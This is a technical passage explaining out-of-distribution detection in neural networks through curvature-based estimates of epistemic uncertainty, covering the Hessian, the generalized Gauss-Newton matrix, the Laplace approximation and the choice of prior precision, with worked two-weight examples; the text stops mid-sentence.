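# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with curvature-based estimates of epistemic uncertainty in neural networks

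## The detection problem, and why curvature bears on it

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a deployed machine-learning model receives an input that differs from its training data. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network gives an output for every input, even one unlike those examples. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs and still returns one of the two for a photograph of a pizza. The network may also assign a high probability to that answer. When a doctor or a car's control system acts on such answers, it would be useful to know which of them rest on relevant training data.

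One family of detectors estimates how tightly the training data constrained each direction in weight space, and flags an input if the network's output there depends on directions that the data constrained only weakly. The estimate comes from the curvature of the loss, the function that training minimises. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) presents one such method, SCOD, designed for networks of any architecture. These methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on an already trained network without retraining it.

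### Inputs, scores and thresholds

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stricter definition, in which the OOD distribution must put nearly all of its probability in regions where the training distribution has practically none. For image classifiers, it uses a rule that is easier to apply, under which an image is OOD if its class is not among those the network learned. For a classifier of animals, a picture of a car is therefore OOD, but a blurred picture of a dog is ID even if all the training pictures were sharp. One could argue for flagging the blurred picture too, since blur also changes the distribution of the inputs.

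Some OOD inputs are harder to detect than others. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, CIFAR-100 is a near-OOD data set. It contains photographs of other things, such as apples and bottles, but they come from the same larger source as the CIFAR-10 images and share their general look. SVHN is a far-OOD data set because its photographs of house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in subject and in low-level image statistics.

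A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If $S(x) \geq \lambda$, the detector flags the input as OOD; otherwise it accepts the input. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs, so researchers usually report a measure that covers all thresholds. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Another measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

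Suppose that 20 ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and that five OOD inputs score 10.5, 15.5, 22, 25 and 30. The OOD input at 10.5 scores higher than ten of the ID inputs, the one at 15.5 scores higher than fifteen, and the other three score higher than all twenty. So 85 of the 100 pairs of one OOD and one ID input are in the right order, and the AUROC is 85%. Accepting only inputs that score below 20 keeps 19 of the 20 ID inputs, or 95%, but also lets in two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%.

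FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive, so readers comparing papers should check the convention. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, this means catching all five OOD inputs, which takes a threshold of 10.5 and flags ten of the twenty ID inputs. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They also warn that AUROC is less suitable when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the detector above, with its threshold at 20, would catch 60 of the 100 OOD inputs in a stream of 100,000 and raise 4,995 false alarms, so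 roughly one alarm in 84 would be correct.

Many comparisons of detectors use OpenOOD, which supports 40 methods in version 1.5. Its four standard benchmarks use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000-class image collection ImageNet-1K, and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K as ID data. Each has near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group contains SVHN, handwritten digits, textures and pictures of places. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 pictures of places because their content overlapped with the ID classes. ImageNet's classes cover so much that similarity of content is little help in separating near from far, so they sorted its test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Methods with adjustable settings are tuned on separate validation images, whose OOD classes do not appear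 in the test sets. On the three smaller benchmarks, the network is a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and results are averaged over three training runs. The ImageNet-1K results come from pretrained networks. No method ranked first on every benchmark.

### What softmax confidence leaves out

The simplest score needs nothing beyond the network's ordinary output. A classifier produces one number per class, the logits $f_1, \dots, f_C$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

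$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{\sum_k e^{f_k}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed treating inputs with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) as OOD. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credited their paper with giving the field its name and still described MSP as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) can rank inputs well even when it is badly wrong as a probability. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so widening the gap between two logits from 2 to 4 raises the larger probability from 88% to 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its mean confidence was 91%. MSP still separated the noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because confidence on real digits was usually higher.

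A further difficulty is that low confidence can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and would remain even with more data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data and could be reduced by collecting more. If a photograph is too blurred to show whether the animal is a cat or a dog, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the photograph is sharp but shows a breed absent from the training set, the uncertainty is epistemic, and training on pictures of that breed would resolve it. The distinction is partly conventional. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the same variability can count as either kind, depending on the model class and the available features. For instance, a second camera might show whether the animal in the blurred photograph is a cat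 or a dog.

OOD detection depends on epistemic uncertainty, which softmax probabilities do not isolate. Training pushes these probabilities towards the label frequencies in the training data, so on a familiar input an output of 50% can correctly reflect an ambiguous image. On an unfamiliar input, an output of 50%, or even 99%, may be an accident of how the network extrapolates. In both cases the probabilities are computed from a single set of weights, so they contain no information about the outputs that other weights would have produced, even if those weights fitted the training data equally well.

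A deep ensemble provides that information directly. It consists of several networks trained separately on the same task, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. If three networks all give "cat" a probability of 50%, their agreement suggests that the picture is ambiguous. If they give 5%, 50% and 95%, the average is still 50%, but the training data evidently did not determine the answer. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles, which date from 2017, as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, but they require training and running several networks. Curvature-based methods aim to get a comparable signal from one network by estimating which changes to its weights would barely affect its fit to the training data.

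### Derivatives of the outputs and of the loss

Let $w$ be the vector of weights, $f(x,w)$ the network's outputs at input $x$, and $\ell(f,y)$ the loss on one example with label $y$. The training loss is $L(w) = \sum_n \ell(f(x_n,w), y_n)$. Five objects built from derivatives recur in this literature.

The gradient $\nabla L$ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It gives the slope of the loss and is close to zero at the end of training.

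The Jacobian $J(x)$ holds the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, $\partial f_c / \partial w_i$, at one input $x$. It has a row for each output and a column for each weight. A small change $d$ in the weights changes the outputs by about $J(x)\,d$.

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, $\partial^2 L / \partial w_i \partial w_j$. At a minimum of $L$, moving the weights by $d$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top H d$. The data rule out the new weights if this increase is large, but if it is near zero, the new weights fit the data about as well as the old ones.

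In a neural network, however, the Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions, and then it makes no sense as a measure of how firmly the data hold the weights. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) avoids this:

$$G = \sum_n J(x_n)^\top \Lambda_n\, J(x_n), \qquad \Lambda_n = \nabla_f^2\, \ell(f(x_n,w), y_n).$$

Here $\Lambda_n$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs only. For the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$ it is 1, and for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, it is $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Whenever the loss is convex in the outputs, as it is in both cases, $d^\top G d$ cannot be negative. The GGN is also the Hessian one would get after replacing the network with its linear approximation in the weights (Martens, 2014, *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*).

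Last comes the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the weights change:

$$F = \sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x_n, w)}\left[\nabla_w \log p(y \mid x_n, w)\, \nabla_w \log p(y \mid x_n, w)^\top\right].$$

The labels $y$ in this average come from the network's own predicted distribution and not from the data set. For a small change $d$, the predictions on the training inputs move by about $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top F d$, measured in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. (Sharma and colleagues print this expansion without the factor of one half.)

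For the usual losses, the Fisher matrix and the GGN are equal. The Fisher matrix can take the same form as the GGN, with $\Lambda_n$ replaced by its average over predicted labels. For squared error and for cross-entropy on logits, $\Lambda_n$ does not depend on the label, so averaging changes nothing. More generally, *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) proves that the two matrices are equal when the outputs are the natural parameters of an exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the categorical.

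### Where the Hessian and the GGN part ways

The chain rule gives an exact relation between the two matrices:

$$H = G + \sum_n \sum_c \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_c}\, \nabla_w^2 f_c(x_n, w).$$

*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) calls the first part the outer-product Hessian and the second the functional Hessian. The second part weights the network's own curvature by the derivative of the loss with respect to each output. For squared error, this derivative is the residual $f - y$. For cross-entropy, it is the predicted probability of each class, with one subtracted for the correct class. If this derivative is zero for every training example and output, the Hessian equals the GGN.

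Training does not guarantee that. At a minimum of the loss, the gradient $\sum_n J(x_n)^\top \nabla_f \ell$ is zero, but nonzero terms can cancel in the sum. With noisy labels, some residuals must remain. Sharma and colleagues argue in a footnote that the derivatives are near zero at the end of training, which is reasonable for a network that fits its training set almost perfectly. They add that the extra term is exactly zero for ReLU networks, because such networks are piecewise linear.

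The second argument is mistaken. A ReLU unit computes $\max(z, 0)$, and a ReLU network is indeed piecewise linear in its *input*. In its weights it is not. The smallest case shows this: let $f = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$, with $w_1 x > 0$, so that $f = w_1 w_2 x$. Differentiating twice by $w_1$ gives zero, and so does differentiating twice by $w_2$. Differentiating once by each gives $x$. With squared error, $x = w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and the label $y = 0$, the residual is 1 and

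$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The GGN has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and −1. If the label were 1, the residual would be zero and the two matrices would be equal.

For ReLU networks, *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) shows that the single-layer blocks of the two matrices are equal wherever the derivatives exist, but the blocks that link different layers generally differ. The incorrect claim that the full matrices are equal is nevertheless common. Martens makes it in passing, and *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) repeats it. The error doesn't affect SCOD's computations, which use the Fisher matrix throughout, but it does weaken the claim that the Fisher matrix is an exact substitute for the Hessian.

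For a two-layer ReLU network with squared error, *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) bounds the gap between the two matrices by the average, over the data, of the residual's size times the input's size. In a training run reported there, the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices stayed close for most of the time. This is only partly reassuring, because OOD detection depends on the flat directions, and a discrepancy that is negligible next to a large eigenvalue can outweigh one near zero, as the −1 above does.

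### A model with two weights

The central idea needs no network. Take the linear model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and train it on 100 copies of the input $(1, 0)$, each with its own label. The labels scatter around the true value with a variance of 1. The loss, up to a constant, is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{n=1}^{100} (w_1 - y_n)^2.$$

The second weight has dropped out, because the second coordinate of every training input is zero. The curvature matrix is

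$$H = G = F = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the three matrices coincide since the model is linear in its weights. Starting from the minimum, a change of 0.1 in $w_1$ raises the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 100 \cdot 0.1^2 = 0.5$. A change of 0.1 in $w_2$, or of a million, costs nothing.

At $(1,0)$ the model predicts $w_1$, which is the mean of 100 labels and has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. At $(0,1)$ it predicts $w_2$, which the training data do not constrain. Training still gives $w_2$ some value. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, that value is 0, and nothing in the output shows that the prediction is arbitrary. This uncertainty about $w_2$ is epistemic, and a few labels at $(0,1)$ would reduce it. The label noise, which has variance 1, is aleatoric and would remain the same even with a thousand more examples at $(1,0)$.

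We can identify $(0,1)$ as unfamiliar by comparing the Jacobian at the test input, which shows which weights the prediction depends on, with the curvature of the training loss, which shows which weights the data determined. At $(0,1)$ the Jacobian is $(0,1)$, which points entirely along the flat direction. The Laplace approximation quantifies this comparison by turning the curvature into a Gaussian distribution over weights.

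Curvature can reveal an unfamiliar input only if the network responds to what is unfamiliar about it. In the example, a model with only the first weight, $f(x) = w_1 x_1$, would also predict 0 at $(0,1)$, but no analysis of that weight could reveal a problem, because it does not multiply the second coordinate.

Large networks have many flat directions. Sharma and colleagues note that the GGN of a network with $C$ outputs and $M$ training examples has a rank of at most $MC$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so the rank cannot exceed 500,000, whereas a ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. The GGN therefore has zero curvature along more than ten million independent directions. The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* bases its method on the distinction between directions that change the outputs on the training data and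 directions in the null space of the Fisher matrix, which leave those outputs unchanged to first order. With so many flat directions, however, the Jacobian at almost any new input, including an ordinary ID test image, will lie partly along them. Detection therefore works only to the extent that the network's outputs depend on these directions more for OOD inputs than for ID inputs.

Some detectors use the curvature of the loss on the test inputs instead of the training data. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this curvature with the Hessian. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, its largest eigenvalue averaged 203 on ID data, 1,228 on near-OOD data and 3,417 on far-OOD data. The network is thus more sensitive to its weights on OOD inputs, but this measure involves no comparison with the directions that the training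 data fixed. It fails in the two-weight model, because the curvature from a single example has eigenvalues 1 and 0 whether the example is at $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. Only the training curvature distinguishes the two inputs. Experiments are needed to determine whether training curvature adds as much in a real network, where sensitivity alone already differs widely between ID and OOD inputs.

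## The Laplace approximation: a distribution over weights from one trained network

Training gives each weight a single value, even where the training data do not determine that value. The Laplace approximation replaces these values with a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights and widest in the directions where the training loss is flat. The mathematics dates from the 18th century. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) applied it to small neural networks to put error bars on weights and outputs, choose the strength of weight decay, compare architectures, and count how many weights the data had determined. MacKay had outlined much of this in a 1991 conference paper, *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*. The method became practical for large networks once researchers found ways to estimate curvature with less computation. *Laplace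 Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a software library that fits the approximation to already trained networks.

### From the training loss to a Gaussian

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. Let $D$ be the training set and $p(w)$ the prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The posterior, which describes which weights are plausible afterwards, is

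$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(D \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw.$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the training labels under a network with weights $w$. The usual losses are negative log-likelihoods. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(f-y)^2$ is minus the log-density of a label with Gaussian noise of variance 1, up to a constant. So the likelihood is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$.

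Weight decay supplies the prior. It adds a penalty $\tfrac{\tau}{2}\|w\|^2$ to the loss, and this penalty is, again up to a constant, the negative logarithm of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $1/\tau$ for every weight. The number $\tau$ is the prior precision, since precision means the inverse of variance. Training with weight decay minimises

$$E(w) = L(w) + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

and the posterior is proportional to $e^{-E(w)}$. The minimum of $E$ is thus the most probable setting of the weights, the MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate $\hat w$. Most training code averages the loss over the $N$ examples instead of summing it, in which case a penalty $\tfrac{c}{2}\|w\|^2$ corresponds to $\tau = Nc$. With 50,000 images and $c = 0.0005$, for instance, the prior precision is 25.

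The integral $Z$ runs over as many dimensions as the network has weights, so nobody can compute the posterior of a large network exactly. Laplace's method gets around this by expanding $E$ to second order around $\hat w$:

$$E(\hat w + d) \approx E(\hat w) + \nabla E(\hat w)^\top d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top (H + \tau I)\, d.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss at $\hat w$, and the penalty adds $\tau$ to each diagonal entry. Because $\hat w$ is a minimum of $E$, the gradient there is zero and the first-order term vanishes. What remains is a constant and a quadratic. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, in this case with mean $\hat w$ and covariance $(H + \tau I)^{-1}$. Replacing the Hessian with the GGN gives the version in common use:

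$$\Sigma = (G + \tau I)^{-1}.$$

(Daxberger and colleagues print the prior's term in the Hessian, and in another formula the GGN, with the wrong sign. Both contributions are positive.)

Along an eigenvector of $G$ with curvature $g$, the variance is $1/(g+\tau)$. This is close to $1/g$, and so determined by the data, when $g$ is much larger than $\tau$, and it equals the prior variance $1/\tau$ when $g$ is zero. Most directions in a large network are flat, so the fitted Gaussian is the same as the prior in most directions. For a ResNet-18, the full covariance matrix would have about $10^{14}$ entries, so practical versions store an approximation.

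### The two-weight model with prior precision 1

The model $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, with its 100 training examples at $(1,0)$, has the GGN $\mathrm{diag}(100, 0)$. With $\tau = 1$, the precision matrix and the covariance are

$$G + \tau I = \begin{pmatrix} 101 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1/101 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The model is linear and the noise Gaussian, so here the Laplace approximation is exact. The Jacobian at $x$ is $(x_1, x_2)$, and the variance of the output is

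$$J(x)\, \Sigma\, J(x)^\top = \frac{x_1^2}{101} + x_2^2.$$

At $(1,0)$ this gives 0.0099. The mean of 100 labels has a variance of 0.01, and the result is slightly lower because the prior acts like one extra training example with the label 0.

At $(0,1)$ the variance is 1, and all of it comes from the prior on $w_2$.

The variance at $(10,0)$ is 0.99, almost as high as at $(0,1)$, but for a different reason. The output there is $10 w_1$, and the data constrain $w_1$ to a standard deviation of about 0.1. The input multiplies that standard deviation by ten, and therefore the variance by a hundred. With 10,000 training examples at $(1,0)$ instead of 100, the variance at $(10,0)$ would fall to 0.01, while the variance at $(0,1)$ would still be 1.

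A detector that uses this variance as its score would flag both inputs or neither. Flagging $(10,0)$ is defensible, since it lies far from the training inputs. But the calculation assumes that the function is linear from 1 to 10. If the true function bends in that range, the error could be much larger than 0.99 suggests, because the Gaussian covers uncertainty about the model's weights but not about whether the model is right.

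### Choosing the prior precision

The value $\tau = 1$ was arbitrary. Other values give different variances:

| Prior precision $\tau$ | Variance at $(1,0)$ | Variance at $(0,1)$ | Variance at $(10,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The choice of $\tau$ affects how the inputs rank by variance as well as the scale of the variances, so it can raise or lower AUROC. The input $(0,1)$ has 100 times the variance of $(10,0)$ at $\tau = 0.01$, but one fiftieth of its variance at $\tau = 100$.

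A standard way to choose $\tau$ is to maximise the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, which is the quantity $Z$ in Bayes' rule. In a companion paper on interpolation, MacKay (1992) distinguished two levels of inference. The first fits the parameters of each model, and the second ranks the models. Networks with different prior precisions count as different models in this sense, and $Z$ ranks them by the probability of the training labels, averaged over weights from the prior. This method is often called empirical Bayes. Integrating the Gaussian approximation gives

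$$\log Z \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) - \frac{\tau}{2}\|\hat w\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\left(1 + \frac{g_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where the $g_i$ are the eigenvalues of the GGN. The first term measures how well the trained network fits the data. The second becomes costly if $\tau$ is large, because a narrow prior makes the trained weights improbable. The third becomes costly if $\tau$ is small. A wide prior spreads its probability over many weight settings that the data then exclude, and each direction costs the logarithm of the ratio between its standard deviation before and after training. MacKay called this automatic penalty on flexible models "Occam's razor".

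When the network is already trained, the first term is constant. Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero gives

$$\tau\, \|\hat w\|^2 = \sum_i \frac{g_i}{g_i + \tau}.$$

Each direction contributes nearly 1 to the sum on the right if its curvature far exceeds $\tau$, and 0 if its curvature is zero. The sum is MacKay's effective number of well-determined parameters. In the two-weight model with $\tau = 1$, the sum is 0.99 out of 2.

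This equation also shows why the evidence is a poor guide for OOD detection. Flat directions add nothing to the sum, so the equation sets the prior width there using only the weights that the data determine. If training gives $\hat w = (2, 0)$, the equation yields $\tau \approx 0.25$, and the variance at $(0,1)$ is 4.0. If the labels had been smaller and training had given $\hat w = (0.5, 0)$, $\tau$ would be about 3.9 and the variance 0.26. The size of $w_1$ changes the uncertainty about $w_2$ by a factor of 15. This inference is sensible only if both weights come from a distribution with the same width, which the single prior precision assumes.

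The other common method is to choose the $\tau$ that gives the best predictions on validation data. Daxberger and colleagues regard the evidence as more principled, partly because it requires no validation set. For OOD detection, validation has much the same weakness as the evidence, because the validation examples normally come from the training distribution. In the two-weight model, they would all lie at $(1,0)$, where the predicted variance of a new label, including label noise, is 1.0100 for $\tau = 0.01$ and 1.0099 for $\tau = 1$. No realistic validation set could distinguish these two values of $\tau$, although the variance at $(0,1)$, excluding label noise, differs by a factor of 100.

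Improving the error bars on familiar inputs can make detection worse. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, restrict the Gaussian to the directions of highest curvature, adding directions until the 90% intervals contain at least 90% of some held-out data. They also divide the loss by the number of training examples, so that the variances do not shrink as the data set grows. On a noisy one-dimensional regression problem with 50 examples, two directions were then enough, compared with 31 under the usual summed loss. This is a clear improvement for calibrated intervals, but either change would hurt detection in the two-weight model. The first direction there is $w_1$, and keeping only that one would give the prediction at the unfamiliar input $(0,1)$ a variance of zero. Keeping both directions but dividing the loss by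 100 would raise the variance at the familiar input $(1,0)$ from 0.0099 to 0.5, half the variance at $(0,1)$.

Some researchers include OOD examples in the tuning data. This targets detection, but the result may depend on which examples they choose. A fair comparison then needs test sets with a different kind of OOD input from those used for tuning.

### When training stops short of a minimum

The derivation dropped the first-order term because the gradient of $E$ is zero at a minimum. In practice, people stop training on a schedule or when validation accuracy no longer improves, and the gradient is usually not zero then. Keeping the first-order term would move the centre of the Gaussian by $-\Sigma \nabla E$ and leave its covariance unchanged for a given $\tau$. Practitioners generally ignore the term and centre the Gaussian on the trained weights so that the network's predictions don't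 change.

The choice of $\tau$ is affected more. Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) found in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* that the evidence becomes a poor guide when the network has not converged. For a network with 2,600 weights on a toy regression problem, using the evidence to choose the prior precision gave a value so low that the error bars were wider than the spread of the labels.

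Their remedy uses the linear approximation of the network around its trained weights. At those weights, the linear model's loss has the same gradient as the network's loss. So if the weights are not a stationary point of the network's loss, they cannot minimise the linear model's loss either, as *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) also notes. But the linear model's loss is convex, so it has a minimum $w_\star$, which an optimiser can find. Antorán and colleagues replace $\|\hat w\|^2$ with $\|w_\star\|^2$ in the evidence, choose $\tau$, find the new $w_\star$ for this $\tau$, and repeat until both stop changing. They compute the curvature only once, at the trained weights, and still take the predictions from the original network. MacKay's original procedure retrained the network after each change of $\tau$, which would take too much computation today.

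### Negative curvature

A Gaussian must have positive precision in every direction, but the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. In the previous section's example, $f = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{relu}(w_1 x)$, the Hessian's eigenvalues were 3 and −1. Adding a prior precision of $\tau = 0.5$ gives 3.5 and −0.5, so the result still does not define a Gaussian. $H + \tau I$ has no negative eigenvalues at an exact minimum of $E$, but it can have them if training stopped early or if someone lowers $\tau$ after training.

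The usual solution is to use the GGN or the Fisher matrix, as Daxberger et al. and Edeling and Coveney do. In the example, the GGN has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so the precisions are 2.5 and 0.5 and the Gaussian is valid. However, this substitution treats one direction as flat even though the loss curves downwards along it.

### Minima that the Gaussian does not reach

The loss of a neural network has many minima, and a Gaussian around one of them describes only the weights near it. Missing some of the other minima is harmless because they represent the same function, such as those reached by swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights.

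Other minima correspond to different functions that fit the training data about equally well. One network might recognise ships mostly by their hulls, and another mostly by the surrounding water. The two could disagree on a picture of a ship in a dry dock, which would be a useful warning. A Gaussian around the first network's weights may give almost no probability to networks like the second.

Deep ensembles sample such differences directly, because each network starts from different random weights and can end in a different minimum. Practitioners with enough compute for several training runs sometimes combine the two approaches by fitting a Gaussian around each network and averaging the predictions.

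### Rescaled weights that compute the same function

A ReLU unit satisfies $\mathrm{relu}(\alpha z) = \alpha\, \mathrm{relu}(z)$ for any positive $\alpha$. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ therefore leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the curvature and the Laplace approximation.

The Laplace approximation can assign different uncertainties to the same function at the same input, depending on which weights represent it. Let $f(x) = c \cdot \mathrm{relu}(a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2)$ be a network with one hidden unit, with the same 100 training inputs at $(1,0)$. The weights $(a_1, a_2, c) = (1, 0, 1)$ and $(4, 0, \tfrac{1}{4})$ both compute $\mathrm{relu}(x_1)$, and the training data do not constrain $a_2$. At the unfamiliar input $(1,1)$, the derivative of the output with respect to $a_2$ is $c$, so this weight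 contributes $c^2/\tau$ to the variance. With $\tau = 1$, the contribution is 1 for the first setting and 1/16 for the second. Choosing $\tau$ by the evidence gives $\tau \approx 0.50$ for the first setting and $\tau \approx 0.062$ for the second, which brings the contributions closer together, at 2.0 and 1.0.

Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, analyse this problem in general. If a diagonal matrix $A$ rescales the weights, the GGN becomes $A^{-1} G A^{-1}$ but the prior term $\tau I$ stays the same, so their sum describes a different distribution over functions. They also point out that the symmetry undermines the classical justification of Laplace's method, which assumes an isolated peak that sharpens as data increases. The likelihood is constant along a rescaling curve, however much data there is.

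Their remedy, $\gamma$-canonicalization, converts every version of the network to one standard version before fitting. For each hidden unit, let $s$ be the norm of the incoming weights and bias, and $t$ the norm of the outgoing weights. The algorithm rescales the units one after another until all of them satisfy

$$s^{1-\gamma} = t^{\gamma}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ makes the incoming norm 1, and $\gamma = 1$ makes the outgoing norm 1. Setting $\gamma = 0.5$ makes the two norms equal, which also minimises the total norm of the weights. The method then fits the usual Laplace approximation and uses the evidence to choose both $\gamma$ and $\tau$. In the original coordinates, this is equivalent to giving each weight its own prior precision, which changes with the scaling. Pal and Rai prove that, given such a standard version, the evidence, the chosen $\tau$ and the variance of the linearised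 outputs no longer depend on the scaling. The algorithm converged in all their experiments, but they do not prove that it always does.

To measure the problem, they trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing pictures, and produced 20 randomly rescaled versions with identical outputs. The standard method gave these versions prior precisions that differed by a factor of up to 4.1. After the Laplace fit, the predicted probability of a class for the same picture differed by up to 0.26 between versions. The logarithm of the prior precision varied 22 times as much across these versions as across 20 separately trained networks. Canonicalization removed the variation, except for rounding errors.

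Random rescaling is a harsh test, though. Weight decay penalises the norm of the weights, so at an exact minimum of $E$ every unit would already have equal incoming and outgoing norms, as it does with $\gamma = 0.5$. In practice, the size of the problem depends on how far from that balance training ends. Pal and Rai's experiments on networks as they came out of training are more informative, but the results are mixed. For a convolutional network without normalisation layers, trained on CIFAR-10 with very weak weight decay, the standard method gave a mean confidence of 53% at an accuracy of 77%. Canonicalization raised the confidence to 64% and reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.248 to 0.130. For three ResNets trained on CIFAR-100, with the approximation applied only to the last layer, the weights were already close to balanced and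 canonicalization brought no improvement. Pal and Rai tested only ID inputs, so whether canonicalization also improves OOD detection is an open question.

Their method does not cover whole networks with normalisation layers (such as batch normalisation), including the ResNet-18 of the OpenOOD benchmarks. Such layers bring each unit's activations to a standard scale. This creates a different symmetry, in which multiplying the weights before the layer by a positive number $k$ leaves the outputs unchanged, even without adjusting the outgoing weights. Antorán and colleagues show that $E$ then has no minimum, because shrinking these weights always lowers the penalty and never affects the fit. The derivatives of the outputs with respect to these weights are proportional to $1/k$, so with a fixed $\tau$, flat directions among these weights contribute variance proportional to $1/k^2$.

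Antorán and colleagues recommend a separate prior precision for each group of normalised weights, which in most networks means one per layer. Choosing these values with their corrected evidence adjusts each group's prior precision to the scale of its weights, and $k$ cancels out of the predicted variance.

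## Turning uncertainty about weights into uncertainty about a prediction

A detector needs one number per input, whereas the Laplace approximation yields a distribution over weights. The predictive distribution connects the two:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \int p(y \mid x, w)\; \mathcal{N}(w;\, \hat w, \Sigma)\, dw.$$

The Bayesian prediction is an average over all possible weights, in which each set of weights counts in proportion to its probability under the Gaussian. This integral has no closed form for a neural network, so practitioners either estimate it by sampling weights from the Gaussian or replace the network with its linear approximation. The two methods can give widely different results even with the same Gaussian.

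### Sampling and linearization

The sampling method is to draw weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the Gaussian, run the network once with each, and average the $S$ predicted distributions. The sampled networks are used like the members of a deep ensemble, except that their weights all lie around those of one trained network.

Linearization replaces the network with

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, \hat w) + J(x)\,(w - \hat w),$$

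which is linear in the weights but still nonlinear in the input. A linear function of a Gaussian variable is Gaussian, so no sampling of weights is necessary. The outputs have mean $f(x, \hat w)$, the trained network's own output, and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$. The variances in the two-weight model came from this formula.

The same covariance can be written in terms of training examples instead of weights. Let $k(x, x') = J(x) J(x')^\top / \tau$, which measures how far two inputs depend on the same weights. For a network with one output, the variance at $x$ is then

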